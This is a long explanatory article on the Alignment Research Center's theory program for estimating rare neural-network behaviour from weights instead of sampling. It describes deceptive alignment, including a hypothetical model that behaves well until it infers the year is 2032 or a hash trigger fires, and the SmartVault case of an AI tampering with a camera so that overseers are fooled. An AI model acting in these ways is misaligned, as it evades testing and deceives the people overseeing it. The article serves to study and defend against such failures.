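# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic-arguments program: a small theory team and the place it gives to experiments

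## The Alignment Research Center and the failure it wants to prevent

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that aims to align future machine-learning systems with human interests. An aligned system, in the fairly narrow sense used here, tries to do what people want of it, so that it is helpful and honest and does not manipulate or deceive them. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, founded ARC in 2021. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026, he had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. In the founding notice, *Announcing the alignment research center* (2021), Christiano gave ARC a single focus, "intent alignment".

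For a while ARC housed two largely separate groups, a theory group and ARC Evals, which tested how well AI agents carry out difficult tasks on their own. ARC Evals became much better known than the theory group. It announced in September 2023 that it would leave, and that December it became a separate nonprofit called METR. The theory group kept the name ARC. ARC's team page lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026.

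The group works solely on predicting what a neural network will do by reasoning from its structure instead of running it many times and watching.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a text converted to numbers, into another. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds the results. Between layers, the network applies a simple fixed function, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A language model outputs a score for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The largest models have trillions of weights.

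Developers start a network with random weights, run it on examples, and compute a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Unlike an ordinary computer program, which is made of subroutines that somebody wrote for a purpose, a trained network has no such list of parts, as a visiting physicist points out in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). The loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples, so two networks can have the same loss but work quite differently inside, and developers can't directly choose which one they get.

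How well a network performs also depends on the input distribution, meaning which inputs can occur and how often. One example is the questions people typed into a chatbot last month, and another is ten words drawn at random from a dictionary. A model's error rate on the first is weak evidence of its error rate on the second. When the distribution changes after training, which researchers call distribution shift, a rare behavior can become common even though the model's weights are the same.

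There are two ways to find out how a network behaves on a distribution of inputs. The usual way, called sampling or Monte Carlo sampling, is to run the network on randomly drawn inputs and average the outputs. This works on any program. The other way is to look at the weights and work out what follows from them. For example, suppose a network has a single neuron, which receives a number from a standard bell curve (mean zero, standard deviation one) and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Someone who runs it ten thousand times will find an average output of about 0.4. Someone who knows what the neuron does can calculate the average as 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989, without running it. The second way is clearly better for one neuron, but nobody knows how to do it for a trillion weights. ARC's program is a bet that it can be done.

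### A model that waits for 2032

The bet seems worthwhile to ARC because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it is being trained or watched, and badly when it judges that it is not. ARC's Jacob Hilton gave a toy example in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025). On every input, a model estimates what year it is, perhaps from the dates on news articles in the input. It behaves exactly as its developers want if the estimate is earlier than 2032, and does something completely different otherwise. Hilton did not present this as something anyone had caught a model doing.

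Training does not remove the second branch. Every training example comes from before 2032, so the branch never runs, adds nothing to the loss, and gives gradient descent no signal to change it. Ordinary testing misses it for the same reason. A tester who suspects such a branch could change the dates on the articles, but a capable model may detect that the rest of the text doesn't fit the new date and infer that it is being tested. A hash function could make the branch even harder to trigger. It scrambles any input into a string of bits and is quick to compute, but nobody knows a quick way to find an input that produces a chosen string. If the bad branch ran only when the hash of the input began with a hundred zeros, no feasible search would find an input that triggered it. Someone who could read that condition from the weights could still estimate the chance of triggering the branch without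 finding such an input. Treating each bit as a fair coin flip gives 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30.

Random testing can easily miss failures this rare. Hilton's example of a generous number of tests is a billion runs. If a random input triggers the failure with a chance of one in a billion, a billion independent tests will still miss it about 37 percent of the time. If the chance is one in a trillion, they will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. Each test also takes more work than a run of the model, because something has to judge whether the output was harmful, and *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a hypothetical committee of capable AI systems doing the judging. That account compares the problem to bridge-building, where engineers are expected to have quantitative physical reasons, and not just a good record so far, for thinking that a bridge will stand in heat, storms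 and heavy traffic.

An event with a chance of one in a trillion matters partly because billions of people may use a model for years. Hilton's main reason is distribution shift. The 2032 branch is extremely rare on today's inputs but certain to be triggered when 2032 arrives.

This suggests a way to make the tester's job easier. The tester describes a range of documents, with the doubtful details (such as who is president in 2032) filled in at random, instead of writing one fake document that the model would treat as real. The range probably includes such a document, but sampling will almost never find it. If there were a method for estimating very small probabilities from the weights, developers could use it to detect that a model has some chance of taking the bad branch on this distribution, and select against such models. The tester would then need to find only a distribution that contains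 the trigger, rather than the trigger itself.

Hilton's audience asked how anyone would think of the right distribution when the real trigger might be something nobody would have predicted. Hilton replied that any adversarial testing needs someone to come up with plausible situations, and that randomizing widely makes that easier. That seems right, though it only reduces the problem. Another listener objected that realistic disasters would unfold over long interactions, not in response to one input. Hilton agreed and said the method would have to cover a model that runs for many steps and uses outside tools such as a Python interpreter, an ambition Hilton admitted sounds scary.

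### From an explanation to a training signal

ARC wants more than a warning light. Its researchers set out the larger plan in Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, which starts from a simple scheme that other people might also propose. Let M be the model, which turns an input x into an output M(x). Build a catastrophe detector C, itself made of AI systems, which gives an output the value 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The quantity of interest is then

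E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))],

the average of C over inputs drawn from a distribution D, which is just the probability of catastrophe on D. One process adjusts D to push this number up, and training adjusts M to push it down.

The scheme has two problems. A model smarter than the detector could produce catastrophic outputs that the detector fails to flag. Even with a perfect detector, estimating the average by sampling is impractically slow when catastrophes are rare. ARC has ideas about the first problem, but most of its recent work is on the second.

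Neyman and colleagues use an example to show why knowledge of a network's insides should help. Suppose an analysis shows that catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, that each holds on one input in a million, and that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then one in 10^18. Detecting so rare an event by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, whereas a few million runs are enough to measure the three conditions one at a time. But the estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If the second and third hold whenever the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Several conditions would switch on together in this way in a model with a hidden "is it 2032 yet?" variable. The method needs fewer runs because it uses knowledge of how the parts of the network are connected, and an analysis that overlooks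 a connection can be worse than none because its estimate is falsely reassuring.

ARC hopes its work will be used in four steps. The first is to explain the model's behavior in training by finding out what in the weights makes the loss low. ARC intends to do this while training is still going on. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 post by ARC researcher Mike Winer, explains why. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behavior. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm equally well, inspecting them after training would be useless, and an observer would have to note each piece of structure as training put it there.

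The second step is to use the explanation to predict how the model behaves on distributions it has not encountered. For the 2032 model, a complete explanation of its good behavior would show that the behavior depends on the estimated year, which implies the change in 2032. The third step is to turn the prediction into a loss, a number that is high when the estimated probability of catastrophe is high. Fourth, developers train the model against this loss, so gradient descent can now change the bad branch. The main advantage Winer claims over testing from outside is that no one needs to have seen the model misbehave.

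The fourth step needs an especially reliable estimate from the second, because if the estimate has a blind spot, gradient descent can lower it by moving the bad behavior there. Winer therefore asks for an estimator that is adversarially robust, meaning one that stays accurate under this kind of pressure. The method also can't require too much computing, or a developer might skip it. Neyman and colleagues consider the case in which finding the explanation takes as much computing as training the model did, which doubles the total, and they judge that increase small compared with the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

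All of this remains a hope. Winer wrote in the same post that the team did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and feeding it to an estimator.

### An explanation that nobody reads

Like ARC, the field of mechanistic interpretability looks inside networks, usually so that people can understand what is there. One of its best-known finds is the induction head, a small mechanism in language models that carries out a rule anyone can follow: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, expect B the next time A appears. Researchers in the field disagree about how far such understanding can go. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward problems of direct practical use. Less than a year later, Cammarata argued in *Neural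 Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of the neurons even in very large models. Both sides assume that the understanding is for humans.

ARC drops that requirement. It wants explanations that are mathematical instead of written in natural language, as its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) described them. Neyman and colleagues expect that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. An algorithm would take the weights and the explanation and return an estimate, such as the probability of catastrophe. The explanation might, for example, break a large matrix of weights into simpler pieces. Hilton has conceded that "explanation" may be a poor word for this.

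The odd definition has some merit. Where the true value is known, researchers can measure how accurate an explanation's estimates are and use that to rank two explanations of the same network, whereas whether a person has "understood" a neuron is partly a matter of taste. The definition also allows that much of what a network does may have no short description in human terms. But nobody can check the result by reading it. If the algorithm returns one in 10^18 for a model too large to test, a skeptic can examine little beyond the general theory behind the algorithm and its record on smaller cases.

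ARC ran few experiments, though that record might lead one to expect more. In late 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* reviewed the group's main publications and listed eight pieces of work. One was a full experimental study, on small language models, and another came with a draft of empirical work. The rest were concepts, conjectures and theorems. The physicist who visited a year later found people at a whiteboard arguing about combinatorics. A handful of theorists did most of the work toward a method meant to run on the largest networks in the world. What were the few experiments for, and could more people have helped, including those who would rather train networks than prove theorems about them?

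## Estimating by reasoning instead of sampling

When mathematicians can't calculate the chance that two things both happen, and they see no connection between them, they multiply the separate chances and keep the result as a guess until somebody finds a connection. Since 2022, ARC has been trying to turn this habit into a method precise enough to run on a neural network.

### The presumption of independence

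*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) states the habit as a rule. If nobody knows how the events A and B are related, the default guess is P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B). For quantities, it is E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y], where E stands for the average. The estimate of 1 in 2^100 for a branch hidden behind a hash applied this rule by treating a hundred bits as independent coin flips.

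An example with three coin flips shows how the rule fails and how to repair it. Let x, y and z be independent bits, each 1 or 0 with equal chance, and consider the probability that "x and y" and "x and z" are both true. Each is true with probability 1/4, so the default guess is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true answer is 1/8, because both are true exactly when all three bits are 1. The guess is too low because the two conditions share x. Once someone points this out, the estimate is easy to correct without sampling. With probability 1/2, x is 1, and the conditions then reduce to y and z, which are independent, so the new estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

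The same kind of reasoning works on questions that can't be settled by checking cases, however many are checked. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin pairs up to N, and infinitely many in all. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, so it is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 percent. When Christiano and colleagues wrote, the corrected estimate agreed with the evidence, but mathematicians had not proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

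The rule does much worse on x and x + 1. It again predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1, until someone notices that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. So the probability in such an estimate accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that the reasoner has overlooked something, the risk that matters most in a safety case.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure, which they called a heuristic estimator. They compared it to a proof verifier, a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and reports whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess even with no arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six of the properties they thought a good one should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, repeating an argument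 should change nothing, and the estimate of a product should equal the product of the estimates when no argument connects the two quantities.

They proposed practicing on boolean circuits. A boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations on bits, such as AND and OR, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1 on random inputs. For one circuit with three inputs, treating every operation's inputs as independent gives 30/64, or about 0.47, but the true value is 0.25. Their best attempt at a better estimator accepted advice about which correlations to track, but it often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

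Their list deliberately omits one desirable property, that every valid argument improves the estimate, because no estimator can guarantee it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimator's guess for A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has moved the guess further from it. This will sometimes happen by bad luck, and someone who chooses which true arguments to present can usually make it happen deliberately. That is a difficulty for ARC, which hopes to train models against such estimates.

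### Coincidences and their reasons

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11 percent of the digits of π instead of 10 percent, someone should be able to give a reason that makes this unsurprising, even if it falls short of a proof. ARC expects the same of a trained network's low loss, which random weights would almost never achieve. If Gowers's principle doesn't hold for networks, there may be nothing for ARC's methods to find.

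In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned this belief into a conjecture that someone might prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, in which every operation can run backward, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

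With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles bits as thoroughly as a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about a thousand such cases. The chance of there being none is about e^−1024, or roughly 1 in 10^445. A circuit with no such cases must have some special structure. For example, it might flip every bit, which turns the zeros at the end into ones.

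Neyman conjectured that there is a fast checking program that reads a circuit and a reasonably short advice string. For every circuit with the strange property, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99 percent of random circuits, no advice does. The program is weaker than a proof verifier because it may wrongly accept a few circuits. The conjecture needs this allowance, because with 100 percent in place of 99 it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof of that. Most theorists think NP = coNP is false.

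An earlier version shows why such conjectures are hard to state. Its coincidence was that a circuit outputs 1 on every input, which a program could check well enough by running a few random inputs, without any explanation. In the reversible version, the cases to look for are too rare for sampling to find when n is large, so the checker needs some other source of information.

The conjecture remains unproved, and Neyman suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, an outside response, showed that under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form implies arbitrarily stronger ones. If that assumption holds, critics could disprove the conjecture by disproving any of those stronger forms. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable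 in its sense and change direction.

Reversible circuits are still a long way from neural networks. Two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin narrowed the gap: Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when a random network scrambles its inputs as a random circuit does. They fed two different inputs to a very wide random network and followed the correlation between the two sets of values from layer to layer. A correlation of k in one layer becomes

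C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²]

in the next. Here σ is the network's fixed nonlinear function, z is a number from a standard bell curve, and the a's describe the shape of σ. The important one is a₀, the average value of σ(z). If it is zero, correlations between different inputs shrink exponentially with depth, and the outputs become nearly independent. Otherwise some correlation always remains.

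ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this test. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.3989, as in the single-neuron example, so two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer. The correlation approaches 1 as more layers are added. Subtracting the average from ReLU's output fixes this. Tanh, another common function, passes unchanged because it treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically.

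Dunbar and Aaronson then stated a version of ARC's conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. It concerns networks for which none of the 2^n inputs of +1s and −1s gives an output whose entries are all negative. This property is meant to be rare, but as written it does not seem to be. Each input has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving an all-negative output, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 1/e, or 37 percent, of random networks have the property. No checker can accept all of those and still reject 99 percent of random networks. The problem looks easy to fix by changing the sizes. For instance, considering only half of the n outputs would make the property extremely rare.

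Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge a harder problem. The remaining dependence between outputs is exponentially small for random reversible circuits, but they could show only that it is polynomially small for networks. Reducing it further may require an exponentially wide network. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They contribute a baseline, a kind of network with almost no structure before training, against which structure found later can be compared.

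### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC used to call its estimates heuristic and now calls them mechanistic, but it has no formal definition of either word. The informal rule, as Winer puts it, is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior you have seen. This applies inside the network too, so if two neurons were correlated on a hundred sample inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general.

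Winer's main example, from number theory, is finding the average of the Liouville function λ over all the numbers from 1 to 2^30, a little over a billion. The value λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(12) is −1, since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3.

Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 values of +1 and 480 of −1, which add up to 40. Sampling divides 40 by the 1,000 points checked and gives 0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator divides 40 by 2^30, the total number of points, and gives about 0.00000004. It assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing the value at one number doesn't help predict the value at another. Checking a number therefore changes only that number's term in the average, and the guess for every unchecked number stays at zero. The points may be chosen at random, so randomness by itself does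 not break the rule.

Which estimate is better depends on the assumptions. If λ behaves like a series of coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 in size, and sampling with 1,000 points is typically off by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate is then about a thousand times closer, but almost all of its accuracy comes from the assumptions rather than the thousand checks. If λ were +1 on 52 percent of numbers, sampling would eventually reveal this, while the mechanistic estimator would keep returning nearly zero until someone supplied an argument for the imbalance. Winer concedes that such an estimator can perform terribly.

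Number theorists have proved that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run. Winer described the independence assumption as unproven but implied by the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the primes are spread out. That hypothesis is now a theorem. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on November 20, 2026, that he had found a proof with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check, and the next day independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

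The Riemann hypothesis does support Winer's example, but it implies less than the remark about independence suggests. It is equivalent to the claim that the sum of λ(1) to λ(N) grows at most slightly faster than the square root of N, which is about what coin flips would give. So the average in the example is of the kind that independence would predict. The values are not independent, though. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) is always −λ(i). If λ(991,332,184) is −1, as Winer supposes, then λ(495,666,092) must be +1, and the two terms cancel. Even the weaker claim that neighboring values are uncorrelated in the long run is part of a separate conjecture by Sarvadaman Chowla, which is not known to follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

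This doesn't hurt ARC's general argument, and in a way it illustrates it. ARC claims that whenever a default assumption fails badly, there is an argument that would correct the estimate. The doubling relation is another shared x, and a mechanistic estimator could use it if someone pointed it out.

The purpose of the rule is clearer for a network that might misbehave. Neyman and colleagues imagine an estimator whose only argument predicts an average output of 0 on n-bit inputs. It then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, practically zero, because the estimator does not yet have an argument from the network's structure that links those hundred inputs to the rest. The model that waits until 2032 to misbehave would also pass a hundred tests in a row, so setting aside such a streak is less perverse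 than it looks. An estimator that is not allowed to generalize from good behavior needs an argument that explains the behavior before it can predict more of it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is seventeen million lines long, far too long for anyone to read, but mathematicians can trust it because a program checks every step. There is no such program for heuristic arguments. In 2025 ARC settled on a standard for the estimates instead.

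### The matching sampling principle

Until then, as Neyman and colleagues acknowledge, ARC had no benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough. It had the list of desirable properties from 2022, and it tried others. ARC's post *Research update* considered requiring an estimator's errors to average to zero over a range of problems. ARC gave up this requirement after running into obstacles even with small, simple sets of arguments, on problems such as estimating the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant). In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visiting physicist had trouble seeing what experiments would test ARC's still earlier work on getting a model to report what it knows.

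The new benchmark is sampling. ARC conjectures that a method based on understanding the network should do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Let M be a kind of network or other program, and θ its weights. It takes two inputs, a context c, which selects a question, and a random input x, over which the answer is an average. The claim is that for every M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an advice string π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

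1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is proportional to the cost of 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its error satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].
3. G is mechanistic.

The left side of the second requirement is the estimator's mean squared error over random contexts. The right side is the mean squared error of sampling, which is the variance of one run divided by the number of independent runs averaged, here 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, for example, G gets about the computing time of 10,000 runs and must be at least as accurate as their average.

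Ordinary sampling meets the first two requirements, since they describe what it does. Everything new in the principle therefore depends on the third, which has no formal definition. Neyman and colleagues reply that ARC has strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide its research. That may well be enough for a handful of people who work together, but it is less help to an outsider who wants to know whether a clever algorithm qualifies. A summary of a talk by Hilton suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but that would first require a definition of "mechanistic".

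The context c keeps the advice from being just a stored answer. In ARC's first attempt, the only question about each network was its average output, so the advice could contain that number and G could print it. A 100-bit context allows 2^100 questions, too many for advice about as long as the weights to list every answer. The advice has to contain something that helps with many questions, which is closer to what we would call understanding the network. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because c could be the code of any program, however confusing. The advice can't depend on c, so it would contain no hint about that program.

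Neyman and colleagues illustrate why the principle might hold with a circuit that has 100 input bits, a default estimate of 0.5 and a true average of 0.49. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. A mechanistic estimator could instead use advice about why the average is 0.49. Parts of the circuit may share inputs, like the three coin flips, and the advice can include this fact. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, for no deeper reason. If the advice states that only those 10 bits matter, G can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with much less computation than 10,000 runs.

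With time for only 512 runs, the advantage is smaller. G can check half of the combinations and count the others as 50/50, for a mean squared error of about 1/8,000, compared with about 1/2,000 for 512 random samples. Both errors are of the same order because much of the answer depends on unchecked values. This is why ARC requires its estimator only to match sampling in general.

### Is matching enough?

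For ARC's intended use, reasoning must do much better than sampling, not just match it. In the earlier example of three independent one-in-a-million conditions, the choice was between a few million runs and 10^18. Those runs would produce each event only about once, too few times to measure its probability well. With 10^8 runs, a tester would see each condition about a hundred times and could estimate the product of the three probabilities to within about 17 percent. Direct sampling would need about 3 × 10^19 runs for the same precision.

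This calculation is only partly mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it still uses sampling to estimate the probability of each condition. Neyman and colleagues think understanding why each condition is rare could increase the saving further.

An estimator that only matched sampling would provide none of this. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 10^−18 and the budget is a million runs. The second requirement then allows a mean squared error of 10^−24. Always answering zero would give an error of only 10^−36 and pass easily. Zero passes whenever catastrophes are so rare that the budgeted runs would produce fewer than one on average, and these are the failures ARC most wants to find.

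ARC's answer is a further hope that an estimator that matches sampling in every case will do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. This is somewhat plausible, because an estimator that never generalizes from samples can match them everywhere only if it makes good use of structure, and a trained network should have plenty. But no theorem shows that the first property implies the second, and a proof of the principle would not show that the estimator works for rare catastrophes.

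The basic form of the principle also requires only that good advice exist, not that there be a way to find it. ARC therefore has a second version, which it calls "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, into the weights θ. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces the advice π, in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The estimator's error must then be small on average over seeds as well as contexts. In effect, E follows the training process, as ARC's larger plan requires. The basic version is the special case in which both algorithms have unlimited computing power. ARC has not solved the separate problem of how E would recognize structure in a real network.

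Nothing in either version lets the estimator check the advice. Neyman and colleagues think this is right, and give the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps the one with the strangest average output. E observes the training, so it can report that the network is an unlucky pick, but there may be no short way to prove this, and G has to accept the advice without proof. They add that a solution would guarantee accuracy on average over training runs. But the guarantee would be about E, and someone who received a finished network and its advice, with no record of the training, would have little basis for trusting the advice.

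In its most general form, the principle lets M be a universal computer, which runs any program it receives for a limited number of steps. A single estimator would then handle every such program, given the right advice. If the context c is the program, there is no advice, and the estimator must find the structure of random programs on its own and get steadily more accurate as it gets more time. Neyman and colleagues call this claim "arguably bold", and no one has proved it.

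It would also be hard to refute, because whenever an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can reply that the advice left something out. That reply would be an empty defense if ARC didn't also work on particular cases, where someone either finds a competitive estimator or doesn't. Winer writes that continued failure to understand even toy examples of structure would be "a huge red flag".

### Solved cases and a partial one

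The earliest case ARC solved under the new standard concerns random half-spaces. Given k random directions in n-dimensional space, the problem is to estimate the chance that another random direction lies within 90 degrees of all of them. This is also the chance that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network is active, meaning its output is above zero. The presumption of independence gives 1/2^k, since each condition holds half the time. But the k directions are never exactly at right angles. If two of them have a dot product of 0.1, so that they lean slightly toward each other, the chance of satisfying both conditions is about 0.266 instead of 0.25.

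ARC's algorithm processes one direction at a time. After each step it replaces the exact function, which is 1 where all the conditions so far hold and 0 elsewhere, with the best approximation by a simple polynomial. The computing budget limits how complicated the polynomial can be. In 100 dimensions, with a budget of 10,000 runs, it can have degree 2, which is enough to account for pairs of coordinates. The hard part was making the algorithm fast enough, because the obvious way to fit the polynomial takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, while sampling takes time proportional to 1/ε². At ε = 0.01, that is 100 million versus 10,000. ARC closed this gap by using Hermite polynomials, a family well suited to bell curves, which Dunbar and Aaronson also used for their correlation formula.

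The algorithm is a deduction–projection estimator, a type that Wu (2025) introduced in an undergraduate thesis at Harvard. It deduces how one step of a computation changes a simple description of the data, projects the result onto the nearest simple description, and repeats this for each later step. Each projection loses some information, so it is important to choose descriptions that keep what later steps will need.

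The method turned out to cover a whole family of problems. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, which ARC published in May 2026, treat averages of the form

E_x[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(c_k, x)],

where the c's are random. For half-spaces, each F is 1 if x satisfies one of the conditions and 0 if not. The family also includes counting the solutions of a random logical formula made of many clauses, such as "p or q or not r". Each clause holds for 7/8 of all assignments of true and false, so the default guess for k clauses is (7/8)^k, and the corrections come from variables that appear in several clauses, as x did in the coin example.

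Another problem in this family is estimating the permanent of a random matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. A 30-by-30 matrix has about 10^32 of them. The permanent was one of the problems on which ARC's earlier accuracy requirement had failed. ARC could solve the problem once the entries were random and the goal was to do better than sampling.

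These results show that reasoning can compete with sampling on nontrivial problems, but none of them tests the use of advice. The conditions, clauses and matrix entries are all random, so there is no learned structure to describe and the advice string is empty. ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions come from a bell curve stretched in arbitrary ways or are chosen by a learning algorithm. For random neural networks, ARC uses a method called cumulant propagation. These networks are more complicated, but they have no learned structure either. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares ARC's goal to a proof by induction in which untrained networks are part of the base case and the step to trained ones is expected to be much more difficult.

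ARC's first serious attempt to use advice was on a network with two layers of weights and a very wide layer of neurons between them. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and ordinary gradient descent trains the second layer's. An estimator can't safely keep only the simplest statistics, because training may have put what matters into complicated ones. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and arranges its coefficients in tables. If the layer of neurons is wide enough for the budget, these tables fit within the advice string, and ARC believes an explaining algorithm could learn them while the network trains.

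To get the network's average output from the tables, the estimator still has to add up infinitely many terms, each a different way of multiplying the tables together. If the middle layer is enormously wider than the input, there is time to approximate the sum by brute force. If it is only fairly wide, the estimator must identify and skip the terms that are too small to matter, and in November 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient way to do that. Neyman and colleagues could not say whether the finished method would be faster than sampling in practice. It might be slower because it is so complicated, or faster because trained networks are easier than the worst case the theory must cover. They planned to find out by running it once they had a theoretical solution.

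## Why the group stayed small and worked on paper first

Since its first technical report, ARC's habit has been to solve a problem in theory before running the method, as it planned to do with its two-layer network. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the group's research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training a model, and the breaker looks for any plausible story in which that training produces a model that deceives people. If the breaker finds one, the builder drops the proposal and tries another. A proposal is ready for its first experiment only when nobody can break it on paper after trying hard.

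### The builder and the breaker

The report is about an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's machinery. It uses a model called the predictor to predict what a security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera could also produce a video of a safe diamond.

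The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since it could hardly predict the misleading video otherwise. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows in this sense. The builder starts with the obvious proposal of adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on easy cases, where people are certain of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

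The breaker now has to fill in enough detail to show how this could fail. Suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a web of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what, and people reason with a different one. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The builder hopes the reporter will find the diamond among the predictor's variables and translate its position into human terms. The breaker describes another possible reporter, which uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

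The two reporters give the same answers on the training examples, because people judged all of those cases correctly. They therefore have the same loss, and training does not favor the honest one. If people had made a few mistakes, the second reporter would score better, since it would copy those mistakes. But as soon as the system finds a kind of tampering that fools people, the second reporter answers that the diamond is safe, so the breaker wins the round.

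Christiano and colleagues did not know whether training would produce the honest reporter or the bad one, but under their rules the possibility of the bad one was enough to reject the proposal. An experiment in which small networks always learned the honest reporter would not have changed this, because larger networks might still learn the bad one.

The breaker's story has to be consistent, and the builder may ask for more detail and look for a contradiction. Earlier in 2021, Christiano had considered a story in which a model simulates the world at the level of atoms and never learns how the atoms relate to anything people care about. This turned out to be impossible, because the simulated world would have to contain the computer running the simulation. A weaker story remained possible, in which the model reasons in concepts that are alien to people.

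Christiano and colleagues agree that no real network is a tidy Bayes net, but they require only that the breaker's case be possible. They also expect a messy network to do some reasoning of this simple kind, among others, so a method that can't handle the simple kind would struggle with messy networks too. Their argument seems right for a method meant to work on every network, but less convincing for one that relies on some regularity in how real networks learn.

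In a later round, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the video with what really happened. This defeats a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a viewer careful enough to check for every trick a human could think of. That reporter would perform perfectly in training but still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

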